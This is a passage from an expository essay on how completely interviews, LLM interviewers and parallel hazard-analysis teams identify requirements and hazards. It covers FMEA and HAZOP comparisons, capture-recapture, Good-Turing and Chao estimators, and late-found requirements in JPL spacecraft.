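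Aranda and colleagues compared analysts with up to one year of requirements work, two to four years, and five or more, and found that the three groups had identified and missed nearly the same parts of the plant. The groups had only 33, 23 and 17 members, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Very few participants had more than ten years' experience, so the comparison is weak evidence about veterans.

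### Heard but not written down

An analyst can fail to report something because they never asked about it, or because they heard it and left it out. To separate the two, Aranda and colleagues replaced the interview with a recording, giving 14 people one about the plant and 10 people one about the app. The plant recording lasted under seven minutes and mentioned every element, and listeners had 20 minutes to pause and replay it. Participants then wrote a report as before. They answered a questionnaire about what they had heard after finishing the report, so that its questions couldn't jog their memory while they were writing.

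| What the analysts did | Recall for the recycling plant | Recall for the messaging app |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed a client, then wrote a report | 42% | 35% |
| Heard a full recording, then wrote a report | 56% | 35% |
| Heard a full recording, then answered a questionnaire | 67% | 71% |

For the app, hearing every element did not improve the reports. But when the researchers asked directly, the same people could give about twice as much as they had written down. Aranda and colleagues conclude that the problem lies more in the written report than in the conversation.

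The figures for the app support them strongly, with a gap of 36 percentage points between questionnaire and report. The results for the plant are less clear. Replacing the interview with a recording raised recall by 14 points, and replacing the report with a questionnaire raised it by another 11, so asking and writing reduced recall by about the same amount. The remaining 33 points are elements that people had heard but couldn't supply when asked.

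The questionnaire results are tentative because the samples were small, at fourteen and ten people, and the app group wrote unusually thin reports. People can also pick up hints from the questions, since anyone asked when the distiller stops learns that it does stop. People who already know messaging apps could answer some questions without hearing the recording, so 71 percent probably overstates what they learned from it.

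Even if this result is overstated, it matters for a hazard log, because an interviewer can hear about a hazard, understand it and still leave it out. Having a colleague question the interviewer afterwards, or having someone check the log against a recording, would take less work than repeating the interview.

### Structured questions and prompts

Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, reviewed the experiments that compared elicitation techniques. Interviews were among the most effective, preferably structured ones, where the analyst works from prepared questions. Asking people to sort cards, rank items or think aloud while working tended to do worse. The reviewers found no clear benefit from experience here either. They called their findings preliminary because hardly anyone had repeated the experiments.

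There was little evidence about these methods, given how widely they were used. Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, started with 564 publications and could use only 26, which contained 30 studies. The studies tested 43 techniques and measured the results in 50 different ways, so researchers had seldom tested the same thing twice. Dieste and Juristo couldn't pool the numbers in a meta-analysis, and instead compared the direction of the results.

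In *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos combine study results much like counting votes. If two studies of similar techniques favour the same one, confidence in it goes up. They added 13 studies to an earlier version of the review, and interviews remained the best choice in most situations. Laddering, in which the analyst builds a hierarchy out of the person's answers, gathered fuller information than sorting, but the new studies overturned an earlier conclusion about how long laddering takes. Counting votes can suggest which technique tends to do better, but not what share of the requirements it brings out.

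Aranda and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which Agarwal and Tanniru had 20 graduate students and 10 experienced practitioners conduct interviews to find out the rules and criteria behind decisions about allocating capital. Some interviewed freely, and others conducted structured interviews with questions derived from a general model of business decisions. The structured interviews produced more rules and more criteria. Graduate students with the prepared questions even outperformed practitioners without them.

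The wording of the questions matters too. Browne and Rogich compared three kinds of interview for an online grocery shop. Abstract questions, such as who uses the system, brought out the fewest requirements, and questions about the characteristics of the task brought out the most, though not from a significantly wider range of categories. Pitts and Browne later worked with 54 practising analysts on the same kind of shop. They gave some of them specific prompts, designed to get round analysts' mental obstacles, and others more general questions. The specific prompts increased the number of requirements, the range of categories and the detail within each category.

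All of these experiments counted requirements without comparing the count to a known total. Carrizo, Dieste and López, in *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, note that Agarwal and Tanniru themselves listed the lack of a "gold standard" as a limitation. A set of prompts that raises the count from 30 to 45 raises recall from 60 to 90 percent if there are 50 requirements in total, but from 6 to 9 percent if there are 500.

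A prompt also works only for topics that somebody has already thought of. In a study cited by Aranda and colleagues, Engelbrektsson ran focus groups about the design of a new tram. Some groups saw a real tram and others saw slides. The groups that saw slides commented more on the entrance and doors, and Engelbrektsson suspected that some provocative pictures had drawn attention to the steep steps. Steep steps are a hazard for anyone with a stick or a pushchair, and the choice of pictures seems to have affected how much people discussed them.

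### Knowing when to stop

An analyst who doesn't know the total number of requirements needs some other reason to stop asking, such as reaching the end of a mental checklist, hearing nothing new in the last few answers, or running out of time. Researchers have studied how analysts decide to stop much less than they have studied what to ask. Pitts and Browne published an experiment on analysts' stopping behaviour in 2004, but Carrizo and colleagues point out that it used a single interviewee and measured the analysts' stopping rules only once.

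The clusters in the recycling plant are a reason not to assume that elicitation is complete when the answers stop being new. An analyst who keeps asking about batteries and machines will soon hear only familiar answers, even though the ash, the mercury and the distiller's timer haven't come up. Exhausting one part of the subject would feel the same to the analyst as covering all of it.

### Language models as interviewers

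Language models make it possible to run many more of these experiments. Since 2025, researchers have used the models both to conduct interviews and to assist human interviewers.

Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o interview students who played either the owner of a hair salon or the manager of a ski resort. The researchers had listed 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resort, and they tried two versions of the chatbot across 33 interviews. The better version, whose instructions were only three sentences long, brought out 61 percent of the requirements fully and another 13 percent in part. The other version, which had detailed interviewing guidelines, brought out less and missed two of the salon's requirements in every salon interview. Reviewers found that the chatbot made about as many interviewing mistakes as students with some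 training had made in earlier interviews.

Those percentages are higher than the 42 percent for the recycling plant, but the lists were far shorter and less detailed. Scores were much lower on a harder test, *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which started with 101 complete descriptions of websites and removed details from each, 632 in all. The interviewing model received only the vague version, something like "a site where I can search for stocks and generate reports". It then had up to 20 turns to recover the missing details from a simulated user, played by another language model, that answered relevant questions but never volunteered anything.

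The best of seven models, DeepSeek V3.2, recovered 32 percent of the details, and Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 8 percent. Hardly any model asked about visual style, where recall was about 1 percent or less. In a comparison with 33 real interviews, the simulated user held back somewhat more than real people did, so the scores may be a little low. The newest of these models dates from January 2026, so current ones may well do better.

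In the same test, longer interviews didn't make up for failing to ask about the right things. GPT-5.2 almost always used all 20 turns and recovered 13 percent, while GLM-4.7 stopped after about four turns and recovered 15 percent. When allowed to reason before each question, most models asked fewer questions and put the useful ones earlier, but their total recall didn't reliably improve. DeepSeek's recall fell from 32 to 19 percent as its interviews became half as long.

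Better instructions made a large difference in a follow-up study by much the same team, *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Without added instructions, GPT-5.1 recovered 13 percent of the details. The three-sentence instructions from the salon and ski resort study raised that to 39 percent, and instructions built around common interviewing mistakes raised it to 52 percent. With a structured checklist of what websites usually need and some rules for choosing the next question, the model recovered 69 percent. The share of visual style details it recovered rose from almost nothing to 55 percent.

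This is the modern counterpart of Agarwal and Tanniru's result, and it has the same limitation. The researchers built the checklist from other website descriptions in the collection that supplied the test. Its three main branches are interaction, content and style, the same categories the test uses to sort the missing details. They kept the test cases out of the checklist, so it didn't give the model the answers, but it strongly indicated what kinds of answers to look for. A team building the first prescription assistant for a hospital would have no collection of similar assistants from which to build such a checklist.

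One of the rules for choosing questions would be risky in safety work. If several questions in one branch turn up no new requirement, the model asks whether the user needs anything else of that kind, and drops the entire branch if the user says no. The rule helped on this test because the simulated user answers from a fixed list. A real user, such as a day nurse, may sincerely say there is nothing else to know about weights and be wrong about the night shift.

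Other researchers have had a person run the interview with the model as an assistant. In *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026) compared 21 untrained interviewers who used an AI tool with 22 who had an hour of class instruction and no tool. The tool wrote the questions, kept track of which topics had come up, and suggested follow-ups. Its users covered fewer topics, 9.6 on average against 14.5, but asked about three times as many follow-up questions on each. Their interviews yielded more detailed requirements, partly because they were much longer, but produced fewer goals per turn of conversation than the trained group's.

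This experiment had no full list to compare against, so we can't tell which group had better recall. Some of the difference in breadth probably comes from how the tool chose topics. It dropped any topic the interviewer had marked as unfamiliar and kept the seven or eight most familiar ones. That helps an interviewer hold a fluent conversation about a shopping app, but it seems backwards for hazards, because interviewers most need someone else's knowledge on topics they know nothing about.

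### From shopping apps to hazards

None of these percentages applies directly to a safety project. The interviewers were mostly students, and most of the sessions lasted around half an hour. A hospital would interview many people, read accident reports, watch the ward at work and have others review the results, which should raise recall above that of one short conversation.

Other differences would make real interviews bring out less. The actors playing the clients had learned the whole subject and had no reason to hide any of it. On a real ward, no single person knows everything, and a nurse may prefer not to mention a shortcut that breaks the rules. Clients asked what they want from a grocery site can also draw on what they do every week, while people asked about hazards often have to imagine things that have never happened to them.

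The lists are also only models of the subject. The one for the recycling plant includes the machines, the metals, the paperwork and several automatic shutdowns, but not the workers, fumes or fire. An analyst could have scored 100 percent by reporting all 51 elements without mentioning that someone could reach into the shredder while it was running, and would have earned no credit for raising that hazard.

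## Teams that analysed the same system separately, and estimates of what they all missed

Engineers on a real project have no reference list of hazards like the one the researchers had for the recycling plant. Instead, they can have two teams analyse the same system separately and then compare the teams' lists. Any hazard on only one list is one the other team missed. With some further assumptions, they can also use the comparison to estimate how many hazards both teams missed.

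Most teams in these comparisons used one of two standard methods, or a variant. One of these, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), starts from the parts of a machine or the steps of a process. The team asks how each part or step could fail and what would happen if it did. They score each failure for severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice it, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first. The method is popular in medicine. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 48 of 62 studies used it.

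The other standard method is the Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), which uses guide words such as "no" and "more". In a chemical plant, a team takes one section at a time and considers deviations such as "no flow" or "more pressure". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what harm could follow and what would prevent the harm. Both methods supply questions that the team members must answer themselves.

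### Two teams, one process

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined two FMEAs that hospital staff carried out in parallel in 2009. The teams came from two teaching hospitals in the same English health trust and had 14 members in total. Both analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

The two teams divided the process into much the same steps. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Together they listed 83 different failures, so each team found about 60 percent of the combined total, and presumably a smaller share of all the possible failures.

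To see what the two teams had missed, Shebl and colleagues went through three years of the trust's incident reports and found 22 about the same process. Thirteen were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were about doses that patients never received, which was the most common kind of incident in the sample and one that neither team had listed. The remaining two were about drug charts with the wrong route, such as a vein instead of the mouth.

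These hazards were knowable. The reports covered the period up to January 2009, so when the teams met, the hospitals' own database already held those reports or soon would. Someone knew about the hazards, but they were missing from the analysis, and half a day with the database would probably have fixed that. The 59 percent is only a rough measure of how well the teams did. It comes from 22 reports, and Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which hospital reporting systems picked up about 6 percent of the adverse events found by reviewing patients' records.

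Shebl and colleagues also sent the analysis to the 56 people who were invited but didn't take part. Three consultants replied, and one noticed that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age, which are among the most obvious things to ask about in any prescribing process.

The teams scored even the 17 failures on both lists very differently, and multiplying the scores makes such differences worse. Shebl and colleagues give the example of two failures that both score 192, one as 3 × 8 × 8 and the other as 8 × 3 × 8. If a team raises the severity of each, the first number, by one point, the results become 256 and 216. A one-point difference in a single score can therefore put a listed hazard below the threshold for action.

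Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran a more controlled comparison in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*. They studied a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five, matched by profession, worked with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One group spent six hours using a healthcare version of FMEA. The other spent two hours using the Structured What If Technique, a faster method in which the facilitators ask "what if" questions about each task.

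The FMEA group found 72 risks and the other group found 61. Only 16 of the 72 had a full match on the other list, and another 14 had a partial one. The FMEA group gave 12 of its risks the highest rating and marked them for further work. None of those 12 had a full match, and 7 had no match at all, among them "failure to ensure patient understands new dose and duration". The groups differed in method, time and people, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

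Both groups' lists largely omitted communication with other services, particularly family doctors, which earlier investigations of incidents at the service had identified as a key problem. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood, or that the electronic record might disagree with the paper record the patient carries. When the FMEA group began discussing whether patients understand their treatment, the facilitators "parked" the subject because it didn't fit the structure, and it did not appear in the results.

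Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to the shared diagram, which covered only the tasks under the clinic's direct control. Both groups used this incomplete diagram, so they had the same blind spots, and comparing their lists could not have exposed them.

### Three measures of a hazard analysis

In 1985 Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, proposed separate measures for the different things these comparisons test. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, write them as fractions:

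| Measure | Hazards counted on top | Hazards counted below |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Those that one person or team found | Those that anyone in the experiment found |
| Coverage | Those that the method found | Those that any method found, if they are of a kind the method is meant to look for |
| Validity | Those in accident reports that the method found | All those in accident reports |

Each hospital team's 60 percent measures reliability, and the two teams together have a validity of 59 percent (13 of 22 incidents). None of the three measures is recall in the full sense, because their denominators exclude hazards that no analyst has found and no accident has revealed.

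Suokas had people analyse the same industrial sites in parallel. Caseley and colleagues report 89 percent coverage and 71 percent validity for HAZOP. Reliability reached 100 percent for hazards in only one of three studies, and fell as low as 50 percent when Suokas also counted the events and permanent conditions that lead to accidents. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributed many of the omissions to people searching more by hunch than by a fixed procedure.

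The validity figure was lower in a later test with more incidents. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They judged that HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified 55 percent of the contributing causes overall, with 66 percent for physical causes, 49 percent for human ones and 33 percent for causes in management and information. Nobody had carried out these analyses, and the assessors knew what had gone wrong, so the order of the three figures is probably more trustworthy than their size.

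A European project found more agreement. Seven expert teams from different countries, including Britain's safety regulator and several national laboratories, analysed the same ammonia store using quite different methods (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). Their accident scenarios "differ substantially in detail", but every team identified the most important hazardous events, such as the rupture of a tank or a pipe.

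This is good evidence that competent teams can agree on the major physical hazards of a familiar kind of plant. Ammonia stores are old technology, and their tanks, pipes and loading arms limit the ways they can release ammonia. The project also excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, where Suokas and Pyy found the methods weakest. The teams themselves decided which events were the most important, so an event that all seven overlooked couldn't have counted against them.

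Even when the teams agreed on a hazard, they disagreed about its probability. Their estimates of how often a truck would break away from its unloading arm ranged from about once in 270 years to once in almost 7 million years. Anyone who calls the remaining risk acceptable needs such estimates as well as the list of hazards.

### Estimating the hazards on neither list

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake, and the same method can estimate how many hazards a system has. The biologists catch some fish, tag them, put them back and catch some more. If half the second catch has tags, they had probably tagged about half the fish in the lake. For hazards, the first team's list serves as the tagged fish and the second team's list as the second catch.

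Let N be the unknown number of hazards. The first team finds N₁ of them, the second finds N₂, and N₁₂ are on both lists. Suppose the second team is just as likely to find a hazard that the first team found as one that it missed. Then the share of the first team's hazards that the second team also finds should be about the same as the share of all hazards that the second team finds:

N₁₂ / N₁ ≈ N₂ / N

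Solving for N gives the estimate:

N ≈ N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

If the teams find 20 and 30 hazards and have 15 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 15 = 40. They have found 35 between them, so about 5 are missing. Multiplying the number of hazards only the first team found by the number only the second team found, then dividing by the number they share, gives the same result, 5 × 15 / 15 = 5. The less the lists overlap, the higher the estimate of hazards that both teams missed.

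Caseley and colleagues tried this on a real procurement. Two contractors were competing to supply Britain's Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle, and each had to keep a hazard log. Independent safety auditors compared the logs halfway through the assessment and again at the end. A different auditor made the second comparison, without seeing the results of the first.

At the midpoint the contractors had 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common, so the estimated total is 46 × 40 / 22, or about 84. Together they had found 64, which suggests they had missed about 20. At the end they had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The estimated total is then about 47, and together they had found 46.

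| System | One team | Other team | On both lists | Found in all | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics in two hospitals | 50 | 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 |
| Warfarin clinic | 72 | 61 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 |
| Military equipment, midpoint | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| Military equipment, end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

Potts and colleagues calculated the figure of 190 for the warfarin clinic themselves, using a small-sample variant of the formula and counting each partial match as half a match. The figure for the antibiotics comes from putting the two teams' totals into the simple formula. If these estimates are right, the hospital teams each found about a third of the failures, and the contractors ended up with more than 85 percent of the hazards.

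### Why the contractors' logs converged

Part of the fall from 84 to 47 reflects a smaller scope rather than better analysis. The midpoint logs included hazards from extra features that the customer later abandoned. Without those features, the contractors had 45 and 33 hazards at the midpoint, with the same 22 in common, which gives an estimate of 67.5. The change of scope therefore accounts for 16 of the 37 hazards in the fall.

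The rest could well reflect real progress. Between the midpoint and the end, one contractor's log shrank by 5 hazards and the other's grew by 8, while the number of hazards in both logs rose from 22 to 35. Caseley and colleagues think that the analysis matured as the teams learned more about their designs. As far as the account shows, the teams did not improve by being told what they had missed, since the Ministry advised the winner of potential omissions only at the end.

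The two auditors may also have matched hazards differently. "Exposure to excessive noise" is easy to match with "High audible noise level". But one contractor had listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications, where the other had written only "Human error". An auditor can treat that as one match, three matches or none. If the second auditor had found 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been about 55 hazards, with 51 found and four missing instead of one.

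The contractors' designs also differed. A hazard that exists in only one design reduces the overlap and raises the estimate, even though the other team did not miss it. The midpoint figure is therefore probably too high.

The final figure may be too low because the two analyses were so similar. Both contractors worked from the same statement of user needs, followed the same defence standard, and used HAZOP along with checklists and experience of similar projects. They also spent similar amounts of time on several related safety tasks (344 and 350 hours). Caseley and colleagues count these similarities as reasons for confidence, and the similarities do make the comparison fair. But the formula works only if the teams search independently, and two teams using similar checklists will produce similar logs whether or not the checklists are complete.

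Caseley and colleagues conclude that identifying 85 or 86 percent of hazards early in a project "may not be an unreasonable result". The experiment is better evidence that the contractors' logs became more alike than that they contained that share of the hazards. The hazards that the auditors couldn't match include two ordinary vehicle hazards, excessive vibration, which only one contractor had listed, and inadequate ventilation, which only the other had.

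### How half the hazards can disappear from the estimate

Caseley and colleagues mention that the result can be biased if some hazards are easier to find than others. The bias can be very large. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 40 are obvious and 60 are obscure. Any team has a 90 percent chance of finding each obvious hazard and a 10 percent chance of finding each obscure one. Two teams analyse the system without contact.

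| | Obvious hazards (40) | Obscure hazards (60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team finds | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Both teams find | 32.4 | 0.6 | 33 |
| At least one team finds | 39.6 | 11.4 | 51 |
| Neither team finds | 0.4 | 48.6 | 49 |

These figures are expected averages. The estimated total is 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53 hazards. With 51 found, a manager would conclude that the list is 95 percent complete, when it is missing 49 of 100.

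The error comes from assuming that the second team is equally likely to find any hazard. Most of the hazards the first team found are obvious, so the second team finds 79 percent of them but only 16 percent of those the first team missed. The overlap therefore measures how well teams find obvious hazards. This pattern is quite realistic, since the interviews about the recycling plant brought out batteries and mercury unevenly.

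A third team's results would suggest that the formula underestimates how many hazards are left, because on average the team would find about five new ones, twice the formula's estimate. But those results would not show how many obscure hazards remain. Estimating that number requires knowing how hard those hazards are to find, and the only evidence about that comes from hazards that somebody found.

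Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, constructed several populations that agree about the items that are reasonably easy to find but differ in how many are nearly impossible to find. These populations all fit the observed data equally well but imply very different totals. They also showed that one natural estimator has an infinite average squared error even if the chances of being found are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no special group of obscure items.

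They recommend estimating only the number of items whose chance of turning up at least once is above a chosen threshold. For a hazard log, that might be the number of hazards that two teams of this kind would together have at least a one in five chance of finding. This is fairly close to asking how many hazards are reasonably foreseeable, so the method could help with the foreseeability claim. However, it leaves out hazards below the threshold, which could include the worst one in the system.

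The estimate can also be too high. Suppose a hospital has 60 hazards, and a team of pharmacists finds 31 drug hazards while a team of computer engineers finds 30 software hazards. One hazard is on both lists, so the teams have found all 60, but the formula gives 31 × 30 / 1 = 930. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem with two automatic searches of one network of citations, one by label and the other by name. Authors normally need only one or the other, so only 21 percent of the citations found by label were also found by name, and the formula made the searches look much less complete than they probably were.

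When teams describe the same risk in different words, the match can be missed, which also raises the estimate. The estimates of 147 for the hospital and 190 for the clinic could therefore be well above the true numbers. When Potts and colleagues' two raters first compared the clinic's lists, they agreed only moderately about which risks matched.

In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) worked out what overlap can establish about missed items when several AI systems search a collection and a human judges what they pass on. If one system finding an item never makes another less likely to find it, as one would expect when some items are simply easier to find, the formula gives a minimum for the number of missed items. It gives no maximum, because any number of items could be invisible to all the systems.

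The same reasoning applies to teams of people. Two similar teams whose findings overlap little have almost certainly missed a lot, provided the matching is sound, but almost complete overlap may mean either that they found nearly everything or that they have the same blind spots. The 20 hazards missing at the contractors' midpoint are therefore more informative than the one missing at the end.

### Counting what turned up only once

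Two other estimates use the rarest finds. The Good-Turing estimator gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. *STADS* (2018) recounts that Alan Turing devised it while breaking the Enigma code. I. J. Good published it in 1953.

One can see why it works by taking observations away. Suppose the prescription assistant has been in use for some months and the hospital has 200 reports of problems, sorted into types. Ten of the reports are the only one of their type. Take one report at random out of the pile and ask whether its type would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. It would have been new if it's one of those ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5 percent. So the chance that the next report describes a new type is also about 5 percent:

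chance that the next one is new ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of reports and f₁ is the number of types that appear in exactly one report. According to a result cited in *STADS*, the root-mean-square error is below 1/√n, which is about 7 percentage points for 200 reports. The bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which holds with 95 percent confidence whatever the mix of types, is much weaker, at 36 percentage points for 200 reports and 5 for 10,000.

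Software testers use the same idea when a program generates test inputs at random. They group the inputs by the behaviour each one triggers, and count the behaviours that have appeared only once. If no test has exposed an error so far, an input that exposes one would trigger a new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing figure from this count is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error.

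This estimate applies only to the next test or report from the same source. If nurses on the night shift never file reports, no calculation on the hospital's 200 reports will reveal the problems that only they see. A 5 percent estimate could also mean either one unseen type of problem with a 5 percent chance of coming next or a thousand unseen types that share that 5 percent. The estimate ignores severity too, so a hazard that kills a patient once in a million prescriptions adds almost nothing to it.

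Anne Chao's estimator is about the number of unseen types. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain the version for repeated surveys, which fits a series of separate hazard analyses. Let T be the number of teams, Q₁ the number of hazards that exactly one team found, and Q₂ the number that exactly two teams found. Then

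number missed ≥ ((T − 1) / T) × Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

The proof starts by giving each hazard i its own probability pᵢ of turning up in any one team's analysis. On average, the numbers of hazards that no team, one team and two teams find are

E(Q₀) = Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵀ

E(Q₁) = Σ T × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ᵀ⁻¹

E(Q₂) = Σ (T(T − 1)/2) × pᵢ² × (1 − pᵢ)ᵀ⁻²

The terms for one team are, apart from the constants, the geometric mean of the terms for none and for two. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a general rule about sums of products, then implies that

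E(Q₀) × E(Q₂) / (T(T − 1)/2) ≥ (E(Q₁) / T)²

Solving for E(Q₀) and putting in the observed counts gives the formula. The two sides are equal if every hazard is equally easy to find. If some are harder to find than others, the formula underestimates the number missed.

For two teams in the example with 40 obvious and 60 obscure hazards, Q₁ is 18 and Q₂ is 33, so the formula gives 2.5 missed hazards. This is the same poor estimate as before, although it is correct as a minimum. Ten teams would find about 79 hazards, 23 of them only once and 12 exactly twice, and the formula correctly gives 21 missed hazards. By then the teams have found practically all the obvious hazards, and the remaining ones are equally hard to find.

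Now suppose that 30 of the 60 obscure hazards are much more obscure, so that each team has only a one in a thousand chance of finding any of them. Ten teams would find about 60 hazards, and the formula would estimate that they had missed 11, when they had really missed 40. Few organisations could pay for ten independent analyses of one system, and even then the estimate would be 29 too low.

### When new interviews stop producing anything new

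Interview researchers often stop when further interviews produce no new themes, a point they call saturation. A safety team could likewise stop consulting people when nobody names a new hazard.

Saturation is an informal version of Good-Turing estimation, since both use how much recent interviews added to judge what the next one will add. It's weak evidence when there are few interviews. Suppose a team decides in advance to interview ten nurses chosen at random from the same ward, and none of them adds a hazard. If each interview had a 26 percent chance of adding one, ten in a row would still add nothing about one time in twenty. So the team can be 95 percent confident only that the chance is below 26 percent. The evidence is weaker still if the team keeps interviewing until it gets a run of interviews that add nothing.

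More interviews of the same kind would reduce that figure, but it still wouldn't cover other people. A hundred day nurses could all repeat the same hazards and never mention the weights in pounds, which the night nurses know about. Saturation can show that one group has few new answers left to give when asked in one way. The same limit applies when a language model produces the ideas. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Good-Turing and a version of Chao's estimator to model outputs, and the result covers only what a fresh draw from the same sampling process could add.

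Chang and Zhang give a rule for deciding whether one more searcher of the same kind is worth the money. If k interchangeable searchers have worked separately, the next one will add, on average, at most the number of items found by exactly one of them, divided by k. The two contractors' final logs had 11 hazards listed by only one of them, so a third, similar contractor would add at most 5.5 on average. At the midpoint the limit was 21, and for the two hospital teams it was 33. The rule doesn't cover a new kind of searcher, such as the consultant who noticed the missing allergy checks.

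Chang and Zhang show that estimating how much a group of searchers missed, without making assumptions about the searchers, requires checking items that none of them selected. In their example, AI reviewers forward 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. If the experts also read 192 of the other 800, picked at random, they can estimate the number of good papers the AI reviewers missed to within about 50, with 95 percent confidence, however similar the AI reviewers are.

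Nobody can do quite the same for hazards in general, because there is no set of 800 unselected hazards to sample. A team can do it within a stated model. If a HAZOP covered 1,000 combinations of guide words and quantities and the analysts marked 800 as harmless, a fresh team can re-examine a random sample of the 800. That would measure how reliably the analysts judged those combinations, but it wouldn't find hazards outside the model, such as the tired doctor. The hospital could instead have pharmacists review a random sample of the assistant's prescriptions for anything that went wrong, whether or not the log mentions it. They would learn how often unlisted problems occur, but only once the assistant is working.

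## Requirements discovered during testing and operation

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) keeps detailed records of what engineers learn once a system is in operation. When a JPL spacecraft does something its operators didn't expect, they file a report, even if nothing has broken. An analyst adds the cause, and the report stays open until someone records what the project did about it.

Robyn Lutz, an engineer at JPL, used these reports and similar ones from testing to study which requirements are discovered late. She did most of this work with her colleague Inés Carmen Mikulski. They call a software requirement safety-critical if the mission depends on it. These probes carry no people, so the harm is a lost or crippled spacecraft.

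### Errors found while testing Voyager and Galileo

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined software errors from two missions to the outer planets, 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo. Testers had found these errors during integration and system testing, and all of them could have had significant or catastrophic effects. She traced each program fault to the human mistake that caused it, and then to whatever in the project had made that mistake likely.

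About half of the faults on each spacecraft were in functions that existed but behaved wrongly. In other cases the programmers had left out an operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. Most of these errors began when someone failed to recognise or understand a requirement, and nearly half of the errors of that kind involved missing requirements. Errors that didn't affect safety more often came from the design phase.

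Faults in how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. The hardware's behaviour was frequently undocumented, so the programmers made wrong assumptions about it. Someone probably knew many of these requirements, but they were not recorded, like the night nurses' knowledge about pounds. Lutz's advice included more informal contact between teams, as well as software that checks its inputs and copes with unexpected conditions.

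### Eleven new requirements after launch

Testers caught those errors before they did any damage. Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* looks at what testing misses, using 189 of the most critical anomaly reports from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. They included Galileo, Cassini, and two Mars missions that failed on arrival.

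Of the 189 reports, 44 concerned the software on board. Engineers corrected code in 15 cases and design logic in nine, and wrote a new requirement in 11. The other nine were mixed, including five too incomplete to classify. In one report, operators closed a leaking valve with a command that engineers had created in advance for a rare overpressure emergency.

None of the 11 new requirements corrected an earlier one. Lutz and Mikulski take this as a sign that testing had been good at removing faulty requirements. The result also fits how testing works, since a tester can check the software against a wrong requirement but not against one that nobody wrote.

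Seven of the 11 requirements dealt with rare events, and four made up for hardware that had failed or had unexpected side effects. Lutz and Mikulski didn't ask whether each requirement could have been known before launch, and describe most cases in only a sentence or two. The table tentatively sorts them by the classes of miss used for the prescription assistant.

| What the software had to handle | Likely class | Reason |
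|---|---|---|
| Both of two redundant units fail and the message queue overflows | Derivable | Engineers knew the queue was finite and that both units could fail |
| Two other overflows in rare situations | Probably derivable | The limits were part of the design |
| Data become unavailable just as the software requests them | Derivable | The timing followed from the design of the components |
| The software uses obsolete data | Probably derivable | An analyst can ask of any input what happens if it is old |
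| An unusual path through the code | Unclear | The code existed, but the circumstances aren't described |
| Debris temporarily blinds the spacecraft | Derivable in part | Loss of vision is foreseeable, but this cause may not have been |
| The software has switched off a faulty component, then its two backups fail in a worse way | Derivable | Engineers knew how many components there were and that any could fail |
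| A damaged solar panel can't deploy as planned | Derivable in part | A stuck panel is foreseeable, but the exact damage isn't |
| The spacecraft rotates unexpectedly when a thruster fires | Unclear | It depends on what ground tests could have shown |
| A nearby antenna causes noise in some sensors | Probably derivable | Engineers knew where both would be |

At least seven of the 11 look derivable, and none is clearly unknowable. The reports don't show what individual engineers knew, so someone may have known some of these without recording them.

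In hindsight, these omissions look more avoidable than they were, because analysts would have had to pick out the right combination of events in advance. A spacecraft with 50 components that can fail has 1,225 possible pairs of failures and 19,600 sets of three, not counting differences in what the software is doing at the time. Most of these combinations are harmless, but analysts can't tell which ones matter without working through them.

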